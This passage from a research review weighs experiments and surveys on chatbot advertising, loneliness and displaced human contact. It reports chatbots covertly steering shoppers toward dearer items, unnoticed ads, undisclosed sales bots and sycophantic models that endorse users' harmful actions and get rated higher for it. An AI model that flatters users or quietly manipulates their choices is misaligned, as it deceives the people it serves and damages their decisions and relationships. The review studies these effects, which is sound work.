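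Tang and Shin report on a study whose participants didn't know it was about advertising. Half of those who saw labelled ads said they had not noticed any advertising language. The ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, yet many people preferred the answers with ads and found those answers friendlier and more helpful. Once participants learned about the ads, they called them manipulative and intrusive.

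The study's evidence on actual influence is weaker. Many participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions, and some said they had "outsourced" them to it, but these reports don't show that they bought the app. With about 60 people per chatbot, the study is also too small to measure modest effects precisely. Its findings on noticing are more useful because they agree with those of the much larger e-book experiment.

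### Dearer T-shirts

A chatbot can raise spending even when nobody has paid for a recommendation. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. One group used ordinary online search, a second used ChatGPT, a third used Gemini, and a fourth used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

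People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched. The increase was largest with the version instructed to steer them, averaging more than €1, or about 7% of the budget. In one conversation about a black T-shirt, this chatbot suggested paying "just a bit more" for something that would last longer. Amazon customers did not rate the more expensive clothes higher, so the ratings provide no evidence that people got better quality for the extra money. Ratings are a crude measure of quality, though, since people may judge a €14 shirt more strictly than an €8 one.

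Zac and Gal attribute much of the difference to product selection. Amazon's search tends to put best-sellers first, whereas the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. Regulators who look only for paid promotion would miss this, because a chatbot can favour well-known brands that haven't paid for it.

### Does seeming human help a chatbot sell?

None of these experiments tested whether seeming human helps chatbots sell, which people who warn about human-like chatbots assume. To test it, an experiment would have to compare a warm chatbot with a cold one making the same sales pitch. Salvi and colleagues varied the instructions and the labels, but not the chatbots' names or general warmth.

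Some of these results suggest that human-likeness matters less than the sales pitch. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot, which is more like a human shop assistant, raised the rate at which people chose sponsored books by only 4.4 percentage points, and that difference may be due to chance. Zac and Gal's participants trusted the chatbots less than ordinary search but still spent more. In the six-country experiment described earlier, human-like cues didn't make people entrust more money to a chatbot. In the companion-app experiments, the teasing farewell worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

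These results don't rule out that warmth makes a pitch more persuasive even if it does nothing by itself, for instance because people find it rude to turn down someone who has been kind to them. One of the tactics associated with choosing the sponsored book, telling readers that a book suits their taste, is also partly a human-like cue, since it resembles the attention of a good bookseller. The influence could also run the other way, with sales language making a chatbot seem warmer, since Tang and Shin's participants saw friendliness in answers with ads.

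Older experiments with simpler chatbots come closer to a direct test. In *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2021), 153 people used a customer-service chatbot that then asked them for feedback. More people agreed when the chatbot had human-like cues. However, giving feedback takes only a few minutes, and people might be more careful with their money.

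In *Estimating the Impact of "Humanizing" Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2021), a clothing retailer's chatbot offered people cash for their used clothes in real transactions. The chatbot had a random selection of human-like features, such as humour and delays before replying. On average, these features made people more likely to complete the deal, but also more sensitive to the size of the offer. The researchers suggest that people who feel they are dealing with a person start to bargain and think about fairness. If so, making a chatbot seem human could help or hurt a company, depending on whether its offer is fair.

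Believing that a seller is human may have a much larger effect. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Voice chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient human staff, but disclosing at the start that the caller was a machine cut purchases by almost 80%. The study is about deception rather than warmth, and customers may since have become more used to talking to machines. Still, it shows that telling people what they are talking to can protect them from a sales pitch, even though a "Sponsored" label did little for readers who already knew they were using AI.

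There is less evidence about personal data. In the month-long British trial, relationship-seeking models made people feel slightly more comfortable disclosing things, but that doesn't mean people would share their salary or medical history.

A modified version of the e-book experiment could separate the effect of the sales arguments from the effect of the chatbot's personality. Researchers could present the same arguments on a plain web page, through a neutral chatbot, and through a warm chatbot with a name and a voice. Comparing the page with the neutral chatbot would show what conversation adds, and comparing the two chatbots would show what human-likeness adds. Participants would need to spend their own money and be able to return what they bought, so that the results would reflect regret. To test the fear about companion apps, some participants would also need to hear the arguments from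 a chatbot they had confided in for months.

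## Loneliness and human contact in experiments

Critics of human-like chatbots fear that people will lose touch with each other, as well as being manipulated. Researchers can test for lost contact by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot or do something else, then asking both groups how lonely they are. Some experiments found that chatbots relieved loneliness, others found no effect, and the largest found that chatbots made people lonelier. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in when researchers measured loneliness and what they compared the chatbot with.

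### Relief after a conversation

The best-known evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In April 2023 they asked online workers to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities. Some chatted with Jessie, a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Jessie was an early version of the companion used in the farewell experiments. Participants rated statements such as "I feel left out" before and after the activity, which gave a loneliness score out of 100.

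| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie, knowing it was an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points whether people talked to the chatbot or to a person. The person was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result doesn't mean that the chatbot was as good as a friend. The groups were also small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, who had failed a comprehension check (including them didn't change the main results). The published averages and test statistics imply a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference between the chatbot and the person, which is as large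 as the benefit. By the same calculation, the chatbot's 3.7-point lead over YouTube could be due to chance.

The second row of the table is hard to interpret because only 37% of those told that Jessie was a person believed it. The researchers analysed only those who did, and they may have had the best conversations.

A larger experiment in May 2024 gives firmer evidence that a chatbot's manner matters. It had 1,381 participants and three chatbots, all based on GPT-4. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points among people who talked to a warm companion and by 2.1 among those who talked to a formal assistant. Loneliness didn't change among those whose chatbot only helped with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited chatbot.

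Human-like design therefore helped users in this experiment, but the experiment can't show which feature was responsible. The companion had a name and displayed the notice "Jessie is writing", while the other two chatbots asked users to wait for processing and labelled every message as AI-generated.

Asking people about loneliness just before they talk to an AI companion may reveal which answer the researchers hope for. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 713 people, in which they asked only afterwards. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who had used the limited chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, adds that distraction and talking about oneself don't fully explain the benefit.

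### Whether the relief adds up

Someone who feels better after each conversation won't necessarily be less lonely a month later. De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment in which 314 people talked to a newer Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while another 362 only reported their loneliness once a day. In the chatbot group, the average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it, and the drop was significant on each of the seven days.

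But most of the relief had gone by the next session. The average loneliness score before each chat was 36.6, close to the scores of people who had no chatbot (37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth). Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster in the chatbot group. The researchers suggest that participants may have found the daily questions themselves caring. The 2024 abstract described the chatbot as reducing loneliness "over the course of a week", while the published one more accurately describes "momentary reductions".

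*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether daily contact has a lasting effect. The participants were 296 students in their first semester of university, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, and others texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers designed to be consistently supportive. A third group wrote one sentence a day about their lives.

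Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that Sam did improve negative moods right after a conversation, which fits the results with Jessie.

Sam may have written kinder messages than a tired 18-year-old, but a fellow student can suggest having lunch and may be just as glad of the company, so the experiment compares the chatbot with a possible friendship as well as with a person's texts. Every group had a daily task, so the experiment can't show whether Sam had any effect. The 2% may be what students gain from two more weeks of settling in. The result also doesn't help lonely people who have no fellow student to text, because the researchers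 provided one.

An experiment with more isolated students had a better result. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes 120 college students with severe loneliness, some of whom followed a detailed plan for using Replika. They shared their feelings with it, completed its psychological assessments and got help with their studies, and their loneliness eased compared with a control group's. This may mean that chatbots help most when people are loneliest, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. But the plan included much more than friendly conversation, so its other parts may explain some of the improvement.

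### Replika or a crossword

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for three weeks, mainly to test for social effects, and 155 finished. The games were the *New York Times* Mini Crossword, Wordle and Connections, which also involve typing words alone on a screen but offer no company. Participants answered questions about loneliness and their social health, meaning how satisfied they were with their friendships, family relationships and place in the community.

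The two groups didn't differ significantly on either measure at any point. They also didn't differ in how much they thought their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, far larger than the average effects most chatbot studies find. The results make a dramatic change from ten minutes a day unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm.

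One difference was that after one week and after two, people using Replika expressed more desire for company, support and someone to talk to, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 in the word-game group. The conversations may have encouraged them to seek people out, or left them wanting something that Replika couldn't give. By the end of the third week, the difference was no longer significant. The chatbot showed little sign of being habit-forming. Four weeks after the study, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, while 62% had kept playing the games.

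### The size of an impact without its direction

Guingrich and Graziano also report a less reassuring result. People who had most wanted company at the start tended to see more of a mind in Replika, and those who saw more of a mind in it reported that it had a greater impact on their social lives. They write in the abstract that this "may be cause for concern", which is easy to misread as meaning that the impact was harmful.

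The measure behind this result can't show whether it was. Participants rated the effect of their daily task on their social interactions, and on their relationships with family and friends, from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), with 4 as neutral. For each answer x, the researchers calculated its distance from neutral, ignoring the sign:

impact = |x − 4|

They then averaged the two distances. A woman who answers 7 both times because Replika gave her the courage to call her brother scores 3, and so does a man who answers 1 both times because he now stays at home to talk to it. Someone who reports no effect scores 0. A high score therefore means that a person perceived a large effect, whether good or bad.

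The researchers used this score in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables a third variable accounts for. A one-point increase in the desire for company was associated with a 0.54-point increase in anthropomorphism, and each point of anthropomorphism was associated with a 0.30-point increase in perceived impact. The product, 0.16, is 57% of the total association of 0.29 between the desire for company and perceived impact. The analysis supports the idea that people who want company perceive larger effects partly because they see more of a mind in the chatbot, but it can't show whether they are better or worse off.

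On a second score, which separates helpful from harmful effects, people who saw more of a mind in Replika tended to rate its effects as more helpful. The correlation rose from 0.61 after one week to 0.71 after three. But anthropomorphism was unrelated to scores on the longer social health questionnaire, and people who thought Replika had helped their relationships were not measurably more satisfied with those relationships.

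The link may also partly reflect how people answer questionnaires, since some may give stronger answers to every question. Participants who saw more of a mind in the word games also reported a greater impact from playing them (a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for Replika), although a crossword is unlikely to affect family life. The analysis also can't establish cause and effect, because the researchers didn't control how much of a mind people saw in Replika. An experiment could provide better evidence by giving participants more or less human-like versions of Replika and counting how often they see their friends.

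### When users choose how much to chat

A much larger experiment, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, shows how results can depend on whether researchers assign the conditions or participants choose them. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. This made nine groups, all of which used a chatbot.

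A later version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effects of these assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The earlier version reported small advantages for the voices after adjusting for how long people chatted. That adjustment is risky because the voices changed how long people chatted, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. It therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, who may differ in other ways.

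Participants averaged about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, but one averaged nearly 28. Those who used it more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, though the differences were small. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot, but participants chose how long to use it. The experiment therefore does not show that heavy use causes loneliness, although reports of it can easily give that impression.

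Choice alone can produce such a result. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Of 100 people, 50 are lonely and score 3 on a four-point scale, and the other 50 score 2. Lonely people have more empty evenings, so 30 of them become heavy users, compared with 10 of the others.

| | Lonely people (score 3) | Other people (score 2) | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 30 | 10 | 2.75 |
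| Light users | 20 | 40 | 2.33 |

Heavy users are lonelier by 0.42 points, although the chatbot has changed nobody.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which would remove the gap in this example but not one that arises during the month. Suppose all 100 people start at 2, and 20 of them then go through a break-up or lose a flatmate and rise to 3. If 12 of those 20 become heavy users, along with 16 of the other 80, heavy users will end the month at 2.43 and light users at 2.11. Adjusting for loneliness at the start won't change this gap, because everyone started at the same level, yet the chatbot again did nothing to cause it.

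When people choose how much to use a chatbot, it can also seem more helpful than it is. In the week-long experiment with Jessie, people who sent more messages in a session felt slightly greater relief afterwards. Long conversations may be more comforting, but people also keep writing when a conversation is going well. These examples don't prove that heavy use is harmless. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

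### Compared with what?

Loneliness can change without any help from a chatbot. It fell over the week among people who only answered questions about it, and slightly over the month in all of Fang and colleagues' groups, which they acknowledge could be due to holidays or the season. In an experiment without a comparison group, such changes would look like effects of the chatbot. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness, but this result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

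The same chatbot can also look helpful or useless depending on what it is compared with. For example, a hypothetical student's loneliness might be 40 out of 100 at eight in the evening. Fifteen minutes alone in her room would raise it to 45, while fifteen minutes talking to a chatbot or to a stranger online would lower it to 33. The chatbot would look helpful compared with sitting alone, but no better than the stranger. By the next evening, her loneliness would be back at 40. After two weeks of talking to the chatbot or keeping a diary, she would start the evening at 39, compared with 36 after two weeks of texting a classmate.

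These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern of the experiments. De Freitas and colleagues found relief because they compared the chatbot with sitting alone and measured loneliness immediately, whereas Li and colleagues found no benefit because they compared it with a diary and measured loneliness after two weeks. Both results can be true of the same student. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a seminar by De Freitas, reports that a chatbot did better than journaling, which is compatible with Li's result if the advantage lasts only an evening.

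The most useful comparison is between talking to a chatbot and what the person would otherwise have done. A widower awake at three in the morning might otherwise lie in the dark, which a chatbot can easily improve on, but a student who would have knocked on her neighbour's door may be worse off even after a pleasant conversation with a chatbot. Experiments that assign everyone in the comparison group a fixed alternative, such as a crossword, can't show which of these cases is more common. That requires a comparison group whose members carry on with their normal lives.

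### More AI and less AI

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a comparison group continued as usual. According to Osmonbekov, 12,365 people took part, and those who talked to AI generally found the conversations pleasant. Even so, they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group, and their mood was more depressed. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

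The dinners are important evidence because they are less open to interpretation than feelings. They suggest that the conversations displaced some human company, even though participants enjoyed talking to the AI. Fréget told *Fortune* that a conversation with AI might sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave a person less inclined to go out. The experiment can't separate that explanation from a simpler one, which is that going over one's problems every day at a researcher's request might lower anyone's mood, even if they did it in a diary. Nobody in the comparison group had to do this. An experiment of this size can also detect differences of about a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the harm could be consistent but small.

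Guingrich and Graziano summarise an earlier five-week study of 149 people, in which those encouraged to use chatbots for social and emotional conversations reported liking other people's company more over time. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots displace human contact, but liking company more doesn't necessarily mean spending more time with people.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 websites. Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw more people face to face and felt better supported. Among the 442 people who answered again two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

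Few of these people had been using ChatGPT for company. For 84%, productivity was the most frequent use, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. After giving up AI, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Someone who asks a chatbot how long to roast a chicken may not call her mother to ask. A chatbot doesn't have to seem human to replace that call, so making assistants colder would not prevent this loss of contact.

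The effects were small, and there were none on general wellbeing or mood. When participants described how their social lives had changed, 42% reported an improvement and 42% reported little or no change. Participants knew what they had given up, and some may have made an effort to see people because they expected to have more time. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about the people who left.

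The French and American experiments changed AI use in opposite directions, and in both, loneliness changed as the displacement hypothesis predicts. Together they are better evidence for it than either is alone. The month-long British trials found no detectable effect of a relationship-seeking manner on emotional or social health. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because the trials mainly compared warmer and colder versions of the same chatbot, and both versions took up the same ten minutes.

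These are averages over ordinary adults, most of whom had other people to turn to, so they can't rule out a benefit for severely lonely people like the 120 students who used Replika. The experiments lasted a month or less, and longer surveys are needed to follow how loneliness and chatbot use affect each other over a year.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot could also damage relationships through its advice, even if it takes no time away from them. Suppose a man skips his sister's graduation for a football match and asks a chatbot whether she is overreacting. A sycophantic chatbot might assure him that he is entitled to his own plans, when a friend might tell him to apologise.

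Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of sycophantic replies in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when a user described deceiving or harming someone. Then they ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Some participants imagined themselves in a dispute, while others discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly varied whether the replies were sycophantic.

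After a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings may therefore train them to give advice that makes reconciliation less likely.

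The effects remained after the researchers controlled for the style of the replies and whether people thought a human or an AI had written them. The effects seem to come from the flattering content about the dispute, so labelling the replies as AI-written or making their tone more machine-like would not remove the problem. In practice, though, chatbots are often both warm and flattering, as the model in the British trials was.

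These experiments compared one kind of chatbot with another. They show that flattery does harm, but not that people who consult chatbots handle conflicts worse than people who consult their friends, who often take sides too. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, not what they did, and someone who feels vindicated after using a chatbot may still apologise in person. A follow-up study could ask both people in each dispute, a month later, whether they had made up.

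Repeated flattery from chatbots might also change what people expect from each other. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study whose title summarizes its conclusion, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. The study found little evidence of changes in general wellbeing, so people can find it harder to be with friends, who sometimes disagree with them, without feeling worse overall.

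## Loneliness and human contact in long-term surveys and chat logs

Surveys can follow people for much longer than most experiments do, but respondents choose how much to use a chatbot. Heavy users may therefore have other reasons to be lonely, as in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Surveying the same people again several months later helps by showing whether loneliness or chatbot use changed first.

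### How repeated surveys test direction

Researchers call each round of a repeated survey a wave. Suppose that at every wave people report how lonely they are (L) and how much they use chatbots for company (U). The researchers then estimate two equations:

L at the next wave = a × L now + b × U now + other influences

U at the next wave = c × U now + d × L now + other influences

Lonely people tend to stay lonely and regular users tend to keep using chatbots, so a and c are usually large. The direction of influence depends on b and d. If b is positive, heavy users end up lonelier than light users who were equally lonely at the start, as the displacement hypothesis predicts. If chatbots relieve loneliness, b is negative. If d is positive, lonely people go on to use chatbots more than less lonely people who had previously used them the same amount. Both b and d can be positive, in which case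 loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

These equations can give a false result when people differ in lasting ways. Suppose Ben usually scores 4 out of 5 for loneliness and chats every evening, while Anna usually scores 2 and seldom chats. Ben happens to have a good week and Anna a bad one, so both score 3. By the next survey, they are back to 4 and 2. Chatbot use then appears to have made Ben lonelier than Anna, although both have only returned to their usual scores.

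To avoid this, researchers can estimate each person's usual level and analyse departures from it. Ben's 3 then counts as −1 and Anna's as +1. *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes*, a study of psychotherapy by text message, did this by including a random intercept, which represents each person's usual level. This removes the influence of anything that stays the same throughout the study, such as personality or a lifelong shortage of friends.

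It doesn't remove the influence of things that change over time. A man who moves to a new city in March may start chatting more in April and miss his old friends most in August. The estimate of b would then be positive even if the chatbot had done him no harm. A survey every four months can also miss an effect that fades within a week.

Even real effects have small coefficients in these equations, because a person's earlier loneliness accounts for much of their later loneliness. In the psychotherapy study, a coefficient of 0.03 counts as small, 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large.

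### A year in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested over twelve months whether using chatbots for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts that use. Half of their participants lived in Britain and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults completed at least one of the four surveys and 979 completed all of them. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. The question covered asking for advice on life decisions as well as looking for company, so some of these people may have wanted only advice.

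The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and with a broader scale of social connection.

| | Emotional isolation | Social connection |
|---|---|---|
| **Feeling worse predicted more chatbot use four months later** | Yes | Yes |
| **More chatbot use predicted feeling worse four months later** | Yes | No significant link |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains the difference by saying that people's sense of social connection is part of a stable self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to reshape. She expected the changes to be "relatively subtle". Her explanation is plausible, but a link that appears on one question and not on a broader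 scale could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn also urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

The researchers also asked about break-ups and other major life events, because a break-up could both make someone lonelier and leave them with more evenings to spend with a chatbot. People who had been through a break-up felt less socially connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more. Break-ups are therefore unlikely to explain the results. A gradual falling-out with a friend still might, since people wouldn't be likely to report it as a major event.

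Hedrih reports that the average frequency of social chatbot use hardly changed over the year, whereas it might have risen if loneliness and chatbot use strongly reinforced each other. The two could still have reinforced each other in a few people while others lost interest.

### What Character.AI users say and write

Folk and Dunn's participants were ordinary adults, most of whom didn't use chatbots socially. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI. It measured wellbeing with six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

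Only 11.8% of these users chose companionship as their main reason for using the app. Their wellbeing was 0.48 points lower than that of other users, after adjustment for how intensively people used chatbots and for age, gender and relationship status. For comparison, the gap between single people and people in a relationship was 0.47 points. (The paper calls these coefficients standardised, but its other figures suggest that wellbeing kept its original units.)

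The association also depended on how people used the app. The intensity score combined time spent, the number of chatbots a person confided in and how much the person would miss them. The self-disclosure score measured how comfortable people were sharing private thoughts. The table, calculated from the paper's coefficients, shows how wellbeing differed for each standard deviation of either score.

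| | Other main uses | Companionship as main use |
|---|---|---|
| **More intensive use** | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| **More self-disclosure** | +0.08 | −0.30 |

Among people who came to the app for companionship, wellbeing was about the same however intensively they used it. Among other users, those who used it more intensively reported higher wellbeing, so the gap between the two groups was wider at high intensity. Zhang and colleagues write that companionship went with lower wellbeing particularly when use was intensive, which is true of this gap. The intensity score also includes being proud to tell people about one's chatbots, which may partly measure confidence.

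The result for self-disclosure is more worrying, because companionship users who confided more did report lower wellbeing. But neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship users by how people described their relationship with the chatbot instead of by their stated main use.

The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show whether confiding in a chatbot harms people or unhappy people have more to confide. The chat logs make the second explanation plausible. A language model sorted messages by how much they revealed, and among the most revealing conversations, 60.8% included emotional distress and 18.0% included suicidal thoughts. People who write to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts were probably unwell before they opened the app.

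The logs came from 237 participants, who donated 4,664 conversations containing 464,687 messages, about 100 per conversation. They show much more companionship than the survey answers. Nearly 93% of donors had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classified as companionship, and donors with a larger share of such conversations reported lower wellbeing. This association supports the survey result without relying on people's descriptions of their own motives.

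The software may have counted some fiction as companionship, though. It found emotional and social support in about 80% of conversations and romantic role-play in 68%. One example of support in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* is a user who wants the strength to carry on a legacy during "an ongoing conflict", which sounds more like a fantasy hero than a person with a real problem. Donors were also unusual, with lower wellbeing and more willingness to disclose than other participants.

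### Emotional use of ChatGPT

By contrast, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that software found no signs of empathy, affection or support in the vast majority of conversations with ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI analyzed nearly 40 million interactions, in parallel with the trial by Fang and colleagues. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations.

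This is compatible with surveys in which about a third of people said they had used AI for company or support, because the surveys counted people and OpenAI counted interactions. If every user had 200 conversations, and a third of users had one emotional conversation each, only one conversation in 600 would be emotional.

OpenAI also looked at the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, the 1,000 people who sent the most messages on a given day. Even among them, only a small group had emotional conversations much of the time, and they were more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend."

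If harm is concentrated in a group like this, it will be hard to detect in averages across all users. For example, if 2% of users became 10 points lonelier on a 100-point scale and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.2 points. Similarly, a chatbot that greatly helped a few isolated people would show almost no benefit on average.

The analysis covered English conversations with American users and left out anyone who reported being under 18. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that few of its customers depend on ChatGPT emotionally. Its figures provide little evidence about companion apps, whose users want a character to talk to.

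### Who gains and who loses

The compensation hypothesis is that people with few friends gain the most from chatbots, while the enhancement hypothesis is that people with many friends do. Two Chinese studies had opposite results.

In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 students three times during one semester, about eight weeks apart. The students, who were 19 on average, reported how much emotional and practical support they felt they got from AI chat tools. Those who felt more supported in the middle of the semester were less lonely at the end, with a coefficient of −0.17. That would count as large by the benchmarks above, but it amounts to about one point on a loneliness scale from 8 to 32. Between the start and the middle of the semester, the link was weak and not statistically significant.

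The later benefit appeared only among students who reported strong support from family and friends at the start. Feeling supported by a chatbot made no detectable difference for students with little human support.

The other study, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. These users were less lonely than non-users, and the difference was largest among people with few family members and friends to turn to.

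| | Few human ties | Many human ties |
|---|---|---|
| **Students:** change in later loneliness with more chatbot support | −0.02 standard deviations (not significant) | −0.29 standard deviations |
| **Older adults:** loneliness of users compared with non-users, on a scale from 3 to 9 | −1.61 points | −0.67 points |

The students' results fit the enhancement hypothesis, and the older adults' fit the compensation hypothesis. Age may explain the difference. A student with few friends is surrounded by people of the same age and may need practice talking to them, whereas a widow who can no longer walk far may need somebody to talk to during the day. People with many social ties may also have been less lonely to begin with, so a chatbot had less loneliness to relieve.

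Neither study is strong enough to settle the matter. The Guangzhou survey took place only once, and recruiters approached people at health centres and community activities, so they probably missed the most isolated people. The older people who used chatbots were also better educated than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for education and confidence with smartphones, but couldn't adjust for how lonely people had been before they tried AI.

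Hu's surveys follow people over time, but a model that separated each student's usual level from temporary changes gave no stable result, so the problem with Ben and Anna remains. The depression figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The average score was almost the same in the middle of the semester (12.39) as at the end (12.45), yet the share of students above the screening threshold rose from 55.0% to 72.9%.

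In the American study of Character.AI users, people with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size. But the link between using it this way and lower wellbeing was about equally strong whether people had many close ties or few, so companionship use didn't appear to make up for a lack of friends or to hurt people with few friends more than others.

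Stanford HAI's article *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says that intense chatbot use was correlated with poor wellbeing among people with small networks. But the paper's own estimates link intensive use to higher wellbeing, and the association is stronger for people with small networks (0.36 points per standard deviation of intensity) than for people with large ones (0.14). Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends. It fits at least as well with chatbots helping people who have few friends, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

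These differences are relevant to the fear that companions will deepen social inequality. If the pattern among Hu's students is typical, chatbots will widen the gap between people with good friends, who will get even more out of life, and isolated people, who will gain nothing. The gap will narrow if the pattern among older adults in Guangzhou is typical instead. The evidence doesn't yet favour either prediction. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and called the question urgent.

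The way people rely on a chatbot may matter more than how many friends they have. Among the older users in Guangzhou, each extra point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence went with 0.75 points more loneliness, even after the researchers adjusted for how often people used AI. Users 1.5 points apart in dependence therefore differed in loneliness about as much as typical users and non-users did. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found a similar pattern in a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Problematic use, a tendency to worry and the size of a person's social network predicted loneliness, but the amount of use didn't directly predict it.

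Loneliness could itself cause dependence, because someone with nobody else to calm her down has little choice but to rely on the chatbot. Even then, it would be useful for a company to know that difficulty stopping is a better warning sign than long hours.

### Time with other people

Loneliness is a feeling about one's relationships, and it can change without any change in how often people meet. A man might feel less lonely because he chats to an AI companion every night, yet see his friends half as often as before. To test directly whether chatbots displace human contact, researchers have to measure the time users spend with other people.

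Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a companion app in the previous three months. Those who used companions more were more likely to say that chatting with AI had taken time from their friends and family, with a correlation of 0.44. But the correlation between companion use and how often they reported seeing friends or family in person each week was only −0.11.

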